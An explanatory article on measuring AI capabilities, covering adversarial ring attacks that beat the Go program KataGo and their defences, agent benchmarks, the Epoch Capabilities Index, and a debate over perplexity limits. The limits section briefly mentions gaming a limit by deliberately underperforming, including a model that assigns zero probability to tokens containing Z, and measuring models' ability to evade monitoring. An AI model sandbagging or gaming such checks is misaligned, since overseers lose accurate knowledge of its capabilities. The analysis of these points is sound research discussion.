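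KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer. They trained attackers against each defended program, with these results for ring attacks:

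| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, longer practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, longer still | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, 2022, after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

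The percentages show that the attackers beat every defence, but they don't rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs different amounts of search. KataGo's developer proposed that the weakness arises because a convolutional network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that breaks down for large groups. The transformer result counts against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may have little reason to explore such positions.

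The repairs helped somewhat. Another new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Blocking an attack that doesn't change took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. By then everyone involved knew that rings were a weakness, but each new variation on them was a new blind spot. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, a paper from December 2025, still cites these attacks as ways to exploit KataGo, but it relies on the earlier research, so it is weak evidence about the newest networks.

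Researchers disagree about how much this matters for other agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because an attacker has few legal moves and the programs are far better than people. They expect more trouble in open-ended work if defences fail in Go. That argument is reasonable, but if self-play causes the vulnerability, it may not apply to language models, which learn mostly in other ways. The Go results show that an agent can be far better than any human on average and still have a gap that a novice could learn to avoid, but they don't show how often other agents have such gaps.

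Adversarial search works best when a computer can score each attempt, as it can in Go, and it may need a great many attempts. Training the ring attacker took the equivalent of about six years on a single V100, an older type of AI chip. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness and sets a minimum for how exploitable it is, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the agent has none, because a better attacker might have found one.

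The search also doesn't show how often the failure would come up in ordinary work. Rings of stones like those that beat KataGo, for example, are rare in normal games. An agent that approves invoices from strangers faces people who profit from its errors and will repeat whatever works, so its owner has reason to worry about rare failures. A firm that uses an agent to summarise its own meeting notes can reasonably care more about common failures.

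### Domains that nobody has tested

Adversarial search explores a known environment very thoroughly, but it won't find blind spots in software that the evaluators never tried. To find those, they have to test the agent in a new environment.

According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), several developers report that agents that operate a computer through its screen score above the human level on OSWorld-Verified, a version of a test in which agents carry out tasks on a real Linux desktop. In *Running the Gauntlet*, Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that such benchmarks miss the agents' limits because they rely on popular applications and fairly simple tasks. The researchers built 100 tasks, 20 in each of five professional applications that benchmarks seldom cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks depend heavily on vision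 and require agents to follow events over time, understand diagrams and other graphics, and reason about objects in three dimensions.

The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks. People with no expertise in the applications completed more than 80%, so the tasks were feasible and the instructions presumably clear. *Workflow-GYM* found a similar weakness in the strongest models, which completed around 30% of its 300 long tasks in more than 50 specialised programs.

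The Gauntlet result doesn't show whether agents fail because the software is unfamiliar, since the tasks differ from the usual ones in both the application and the visual skills they require. An agent might fail at the 3D modeller because it has never used one, or because it can't judge depth in any program. Testing the same visual skills in familiar software would help to separate the two causes. The distinction matters to a buyer because a manual or some practice might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

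The result also dates from June 2026, and scores on new tests can rise within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, so the 19.1% is a poor guide to what current agents can do. Once the result is published, developers know that agents struggle with circuit-design software, so the weakness is no longer a blind spot for them, and they can train agents on similar tasks. A later high score may then reflect practice with those five applications, and agents would have to be tested on another unfamiliar one to see whether the skill extends further.

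Evaluators are already filling many of the gaps. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists recent tests in clinical software, computer-aided design, simulated laboratory instruments and professional data systems. Some cover less of a domain than a buyer might assume. ScreenSpot-Pro, for example, tests whether an agent can find the right place on the screen of a professional program, but not whether it can finish a job there. Researchers call this kind of coverage content validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as whether a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure.

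The main limit of testing agents in unfamiliar environments is that somebody has to think of those environments. Choosing them from an outside list reduces the reliance on imagination. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark built with more than 250 industry experts, bases its choice of industries on the US government's classification of occupations. But a list of occupations can still miss differences among the people an agent works for. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks cover web, desktop and mobile tasks and even some aspects of accessibility, but don't fully capture how well computer-use agents serve blind people in everyday tasks. For example, an agent could fill in a form correctly and still leave a blind user unable to check what it had entered.

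## The case for a single number

Agent B is hypothetical, and real agents may seldom be so lopsided. If an agent's scores in different domains mostly rise and fall together, a buyer can get most of the information in a profile from one number, and much of the rest may be noise.

Domain scores based on few tasks are noisy, which strengthens the case for a single number. When an agent's true success rates differ little between domains, its overall score can predict its performance in a domain better than its score in that domain does. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks, and its true success rates vary between domains with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If only ten of the tasks are in law, its law score has a standard error of almost 13 points. The overall score will typically be about 5 points away from the agent's true success rate in law, while the law score will typically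 be about 13 points away. The best estimate combines the two but gives the law score only about 14% of the weight.

So the case depends on how far the scores of real models move together.

### How the Epoch index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which is meant to track progress over many years. No single benchmark can do this. For example, GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, although GPT-2 is much better. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test.

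The method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here the test-takers are AI models, and a whole benchmark takes the place of a question. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

*C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*ᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *α*ᵦ, sets how sharply scores climb around that point and is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones.

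On this scale GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. On three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4, the formula gives these scores:

| Difficulty of benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99.9% | 4 points |
| 2 | 28% | 93% | 65 points |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

The difference in capability is the same in every row, but only the benchmark in the middle shows it clearly.

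To estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out any model with three scores or fewer. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds.

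The data don't determine the scale, because predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and measure everything else relative to those values. The published index uses larger numbers. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 scores about 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

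The method keeps scores comparable when the tests change, which ordinary averages do not. In the ECI, results from models that have taken both old and new tests show how much harder the new ones are, so even models with no test in common can be compared. But a model's index depends on which tests it took. If B's developer published only coding, writing and research results, B would look better than it is.

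On average, the predictions account for 71% of the variation in actual scores (an R² of 0.71) for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The fit used these same scores and has 253 adjustable numbers, so predictions of new scores would probably be somewhat worse.

The exceptions follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trained more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

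### Ranking and forecasting

The ECI is best at ranking models over a long period. A ranking needs only the order to be right, and errors on particular benchmarks partly cancel out.

Forecasting is harder because the distances between scores also have to be meaningful. Ho and colleagues interpret these distances by linking the index to time horizons, a measure from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a given success rate. The researchers fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, getting an R² of 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

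The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. According to the fitted line, that multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, every year. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A forecast that wide is still useful for planning, but it doesn't show which 17-week jobs a model could do.

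It also assumes a steady pace. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the pace changed in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. A single number is useful for noticing such a change, since a jump on one benchmark could just reflect training for that benchmark.

### How closely benchmarks agree

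Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Across 17 benchmarks, the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its analysis give these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

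If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both tests about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated tests. The figure is only slightly higher for tests in the same category (about 80%) than for tests in different categories (about 75%). Someone who guesses that the model better at mathematics is also better at coding will therefore be right about three-quarters of the time.

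In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham looks for what remains in benchmark scores after general capability is taken out. Burnham uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

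The largest component accounted for about half the variance. All its main weights were positive and of similar size, so it is a general measure of doing well. Burnham compared the remaining components with those from random data of the same shape. One was borderline significant, and the others looked like noise.

Models score high on that borderline component if they do well at operating computers and other agent tasks but relatively badly at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as typical of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so the component got the name "Claudiness".

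Most models haven't been tested on most benchmarks, so Burnham filled in the missing scores using those of the five most similar models. That may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

### One ability or many

Burnham offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can raise only that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be improved on its own, but customers want all of them, so developers improve them all at once.

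AI's history has examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

The distinction matters most for work that nobody has tested. A high index is a good reason to trust an agent in an unfamiliar domain in the deep world, but in the contingent world this is true only if the developer has worked on something similar.

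Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, though they might spend the money even if training carried over well between domains.

A better test would be a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. If scores on it track the general component, that favours the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the sample. The professional software in *Running the Gauntlet* comes close to what Burnham has in mind, but a low best score may only mean that the tasks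 are hard, so the relevant evidence is whether models with a higher index do better there. Experiments that train a model in one domain and measure its performance in others address the cause more directly.

Psychologists have argued about whether a single general ability explains test performance since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain the correlations. Godfrey Thomson replied that they could arise without any single cause if each test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies Spearman's approach to the scores of 39 AI models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with scores on all five of the main tests, the largest component accounts for 90% of the variance,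 compared with the usual 40 to 60% in people.

Krakauer then splits the models by release date, using four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding:

| Period | Models | Share of variance in largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, and Krakauer reads it as a sign of growing specialisation. That would fit the contingent world, but the samples are tiny. With four models, the largest component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and the drop to 64% is best treated as a hypothesis to test with more data.

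### What all models share

The main objection to all these analyses is that they detect only differences between models. The correlation between tests *x* and *y* is

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the average scores. Each score enters only as a distance from the average for its test, so the average itself drops out. Four invented models show what this can hide:

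| | Coding | Mathematics | Reading scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 65 | 6 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 75 | 7 |
| Model 4 | 90 | 85 | 8 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 1, and once the tests are on a common scale, a single component accounts for all the variance. Yet every model fails more than 90% of the scans. If every model scored exactly 5 on the scan test, the correlation formula would divide zero by zero, and an analyst would have to drop that test.

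An ability shared by all models disappears in the same way. Nearly all benchmarks require a model to follow written instructions, but if all the models do this equally well, no component for it appears. Krakauer points out that when the best models get close to full marks on a benchmark, their scores no longer vary, so the benchmark is useless for this kind of analysis. Tests that every model fails have the same problem. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, for example, it could have added almost nothing to a correlation study, even though it tested something that people could do and models couldn't.

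Test scores can correlate highly even when all the models share a serious weakness. The versions of the Go program KataGo that researchers attacked are probably an example. A tournament among them would have ranked them by strength without revealing that they all misjudged rings of stones.

The ECI partly addresses this problem because its formula keeps information that a correlation discards. A scan-reading test on which every model scored between 5 and 8% would get a high difficulty, and anyone who looked it up could see that the models did poorly. But people quote the models' capabilities far more often than the benchmarks' difficulties. The formula also misses weaknesses in domains that no benchmark covers and weaknesses confined to a small part of a benchmark. Some researchers therefore extend the method, for example by estimating four abilities per model or, in a system called ADeLe,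 by rating the demands of each question.

### Choosing between close rivals

The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. If a benchmark covers only recent models, its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

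A buyer chooses among models of similar capability, not between models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude Opus. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, but the models on the buyer's shortlist have only a quarter of the usual spread on one test. Under standard assumptions, the correlation within the shortlist falls to about 0.46. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, less than a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Among models that close, a specialty such as Claude's in coding can easily outweigh the difference in general capability.

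The choice of tests also matters. The ECI's median correlation with its component benchmarks is 0.90, but its correlation with one of them is only 0.46. A buyer whose work resembles that benchmark would learn little from the index. Adding more tests of vision or of work in other languages could also change which models rank highest.

For choosing an agent, then, a single number is good at ruling out models that are far behind and poor at separating the leaders.

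### One number as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should share a single number measuring how well their models predict text, and should base common safety standards on it (Pachocki, 2026).

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is pretraining. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its loss over *N* tokens is

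*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is e to the power *L*. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. After pretraining comes post-training, which includes reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

Pachocki's argument is close to the deep reading. He thinks developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) a very large body of data, and that surprising new abilities arrive mainly as prediction improves. In a passage that David Manheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be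 or whether anyone is testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking models' alignment to get worse. He therefore argues that developers should commit to limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

The best argument for a single number is that a limit on perplexity would apply even to dangerous abilities that nobody had anticipated, while a profile covers only the domains that somebody thought to test.

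However, perplexity doesn't measure the effect of anything done after pretraining. OpenAI measured it on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ, although the models came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

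Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them:

- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.
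- Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation.
- A limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan's evidence for the first drawback compares loss with Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
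| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on prediction would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss before post-training and its release date, which captures improvement from everything except better prediction. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall (95% interval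 35 to 75%). Measuring loss on web pages instead of code made little difference.

By this estimate, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, particularly once a limit is in force. The figure could be too low, because developers would move staff and computers into post-training. It could also be too high, because open models can learn from the output of stronger closed models, so some of their gains may come indirectly from the closed models' better pretraining.

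The problem of comparing companies is easier to solve. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 30, but one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 30. Their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0. Manheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic sooner. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy.

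Gaming is harder to prevent when a score is used to limit models rather than rank them, because developers then want their models to look less capable, and doing worse on purpose is easy. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but might miss subtler ones. Manheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most of the alternatives.

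Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This small profile covers the risks a limit is meant to control. It would have shown the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3, although developers could also hold back on capability tests.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on perplexity as one part of a wider agreement, since even an incomplete limit gains time and can be amended. They worry more about research that continues while the limit holds. A company could keep finding better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict progress on those methods too.

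## How capability profiles are built

The three measures that Kaplan would add to perplexity form a small profile with a narrow purpose, so its domains follow from the risks it is meant to control. Domains for a general-purpose agent are much harder to choose because nobody can list everything that people might ask it to do. Evaluators have drawn them from theories of human intelligence, the demands of individual test questions, statistical patterns in scores, and the kinds of work that people give to agents.

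### Domains from human psychology

Psychologists have given people mental tests for more than a century and have grouped together the tests that the same people tend to do well on. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of this work, divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and divides each of these into narrower ones. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It uses the theory to make this definition specific, giving ten broad abilities 10 points each and dividing the points among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

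They scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Both are now well behind the frontier, so the scores are mainly useful as an example of a profile:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
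| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and zero in storing memories, which its total of 57 doesn't show. The 30-point improvement came from seven domains, while the scores for storing memories, retrieving them and speed stayed the same. The zero for storing memories would matter to a firm that wants an agent to learn a job over several months, although a scaffold that saves notes between sessions could partly make up for it.

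Hendrycks and colleagues describe many tasks for each ability but don't supply a fixed test. Anyone can assess a model by hand and add the best benchmarks available at the time. Their definition therefore won't become outdated as a benchmark does, but two assessors could give the same model different scores.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter procedure in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition complete the list, and each draws on several of the basic eight. To build a profile, evaluators would:

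1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They should keep the tasks private, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent party check the tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain that figure is.

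The human sample makes scores in different domains comparable. Suppose a system answers 90% of the attention questions and 40% of the reasoning questions, while the median person answers 95% and 30%. The system is below the human median in attention and above it in reasoning, even though its raw score is higher in attention. Percentiles are less useful where AI has overtaken people, because a system that beats everyone in the sample can't score any higher.

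Tools complicate the comparison, because a test of an agent's memory for historical events becomes a test of its searching if it can search the web. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use.

So far, Burnell and colleagues have only proposed this method. They give three invented profiles but none of a real system, and they find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, Google DeepMind launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

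The main weakness of borrowing from psychology is that a list of human abilities may not suit AI. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another, so it may omit an ability that almost every adult has, even if AI systems lack it. (Correlations between benchmarks miss whatever all models have in common for the same reason.) DeepMind's list has less of this problem because it also draws on brain imaging and studies of patients.

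It is also unclear what a low score means for a particular job. A firm that wants an agent to process insurance claims would find it hard to act on a low score in executive functions. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. They recommend testing an agent on the actual work before deploying it.

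### Domains from the demands of questions

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, start from the questions in a test. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), involves rating how much of each ability a question requires and then finding the level at which a model starts to fail. They use 18 scales:

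| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences, including law and medicine; formal sciences, including mathematics; everyday life |
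| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is; how long a competent person would need to answer it |

The last two scales help separate ability from other influences on the score. A model may get a familiar question right because it saw the answer in training. A model is also more likely to fail a question made up of ten easy sums than a question with only one, although both require the same skill at arithmetic. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

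Each scale starts at 0 and has a rubric that describes the levels up to 5 and gives three example questions for each. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues use this rule to make a level in logic comparable with the same level in chemistry, but they haven't calibrated it on real people, and not every example fits. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test might count as level 4 in modelling other minds. In this test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to work out where Sally will look for it. Under the rule, about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 4 question, but far more adults than that would pass this test.

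GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. People usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce all 289,944 ratings. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 items and discussed the larger disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o and the group averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. All five raters co-wrote the paper, so outside raters might agree less.

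To measure a model on one scale, Zhou and colleagues sort the questions by their level on that scale, leaving out any question with a higher level on another scale. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For example, about 3,800 of the questions mainly test knowledge of the natural sciences. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower its overall score to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

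Doing this for all 18 scales gives a profile. Among the 15 models the team tested, larger ones generally had more knowledge. Reasoning models were better at logic and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect, but also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds.

These profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its ability is 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logic. A typical GSM8K question needs only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logic, while OlymMATH Hard often needs level 4 or 5. The model also scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy and 59.1% on GPQA, whose questions need less reasoning but much more scientific knowledge. Someone who used only one of these tests could conclude that the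 model reasons very well or hardly at all.

### Predicting success on new tasks

A profile is more useful if it helps predict which jobs an agent will fail. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the demand ratings of past questions and whether the model got them right. The program estimated the model's chance of success on questions outside its training data.

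They measured its accuracy mainly by AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right received a higher estimate than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also measured calibration error, the typical gap between the estimated and actual success rates. These are averages over the 15 models, with the more accurate models counting for more:

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
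|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5 here, because it gives every question the same chance of success. For a fairer comparison, the team trained a language model to predict success from each question's text. It matched ADeLe on familiar tasks, but its AUROC was 0.79 on new tasks and dropped much more than ADeLe's on new benchmarks. It also took about 300 GPU hours for each of the 15 models, while ADeLe took 4 seconds on a laptop chip once the questions had ratings.

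Some models were easier to predict than others. AUROC ranged from 0.77 for Davinci-002 to 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and from 0.73 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.85 for GPT-4o on new ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the percentage of predictions that were right.

With predictions of this quality, a firm could give a person or a stronger model the jobs most likely to fail. It would still miss many failures, especially on jobs unlike those in the benchmarks. Among such unfamiliar jobs, if the firm compared one the model would fail with one it would complete, the first would have the higher estimated chance of success about a quarter of the time.

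All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and few of the questions reach level 5, so the test needs harder questions to measure current models well. The scales cover only text, and the team left out questions with long answers or more than one valid answer. Much of the work people give agents falls outside these limits. A rater would probably also find it much harder to assign a level to a project lasting several days than to an exam question.

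### Benchmarks that measure something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A capability profile depends heavily on it, because evaluators often score a domain using whichever benchmark has a matching name.

ADeLe's ratings can be used to check whether a benchmark measures what it claims to. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as measuring a dimension if its questions average at least level 2 on that dimension, with a standard deviation of at least 1. The benchmark should also average below 2 on every dimension it doesn't claim to measure. The ADeLe Team turned this into a percentage by taking all the dimensions that a benchmark either claims to measure or does measure, and calculating the share that it both claims to measure and does.

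By this standard, SciBench, a test of scientific problem-solving, did best of 14 benchmarks, at 40%. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, scored 17%, and nine of the benchmarks scored zero. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but it met the conditions on only one dimension, attention, which is finding the right details in the text. A developer who used it for the medical entry in a profile might be reporting mostly on how well the model searches a patient's notes.

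But the conditions are strict, and a benchmark that gets zero may still be useful. If a quarter of the questions in a broad test need level 4 in physics and the rest need none, physics averages 1 and doesn't count, however good the physics questions are. A test in which every question needs level 3 in logic also fails, because its standard deviation is zero, although it could separate models that can handle level 3 from those that can't. The team also had to translate each benchmark's aims into its own 18 scales, and those translations are open to dispute. The finding that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents seems more reliable than any of the percentages.

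### Domains from patterns in scores

Evaluators can also let a computer look for groups of benchmarks on which the same models do well. In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index in this way, from one ability to four. In their version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × σ(*a*₁*C*₁ + *a*₂*C*₂ + *a*₃*C*₃ + *a*₄*C*₄ − *D*)

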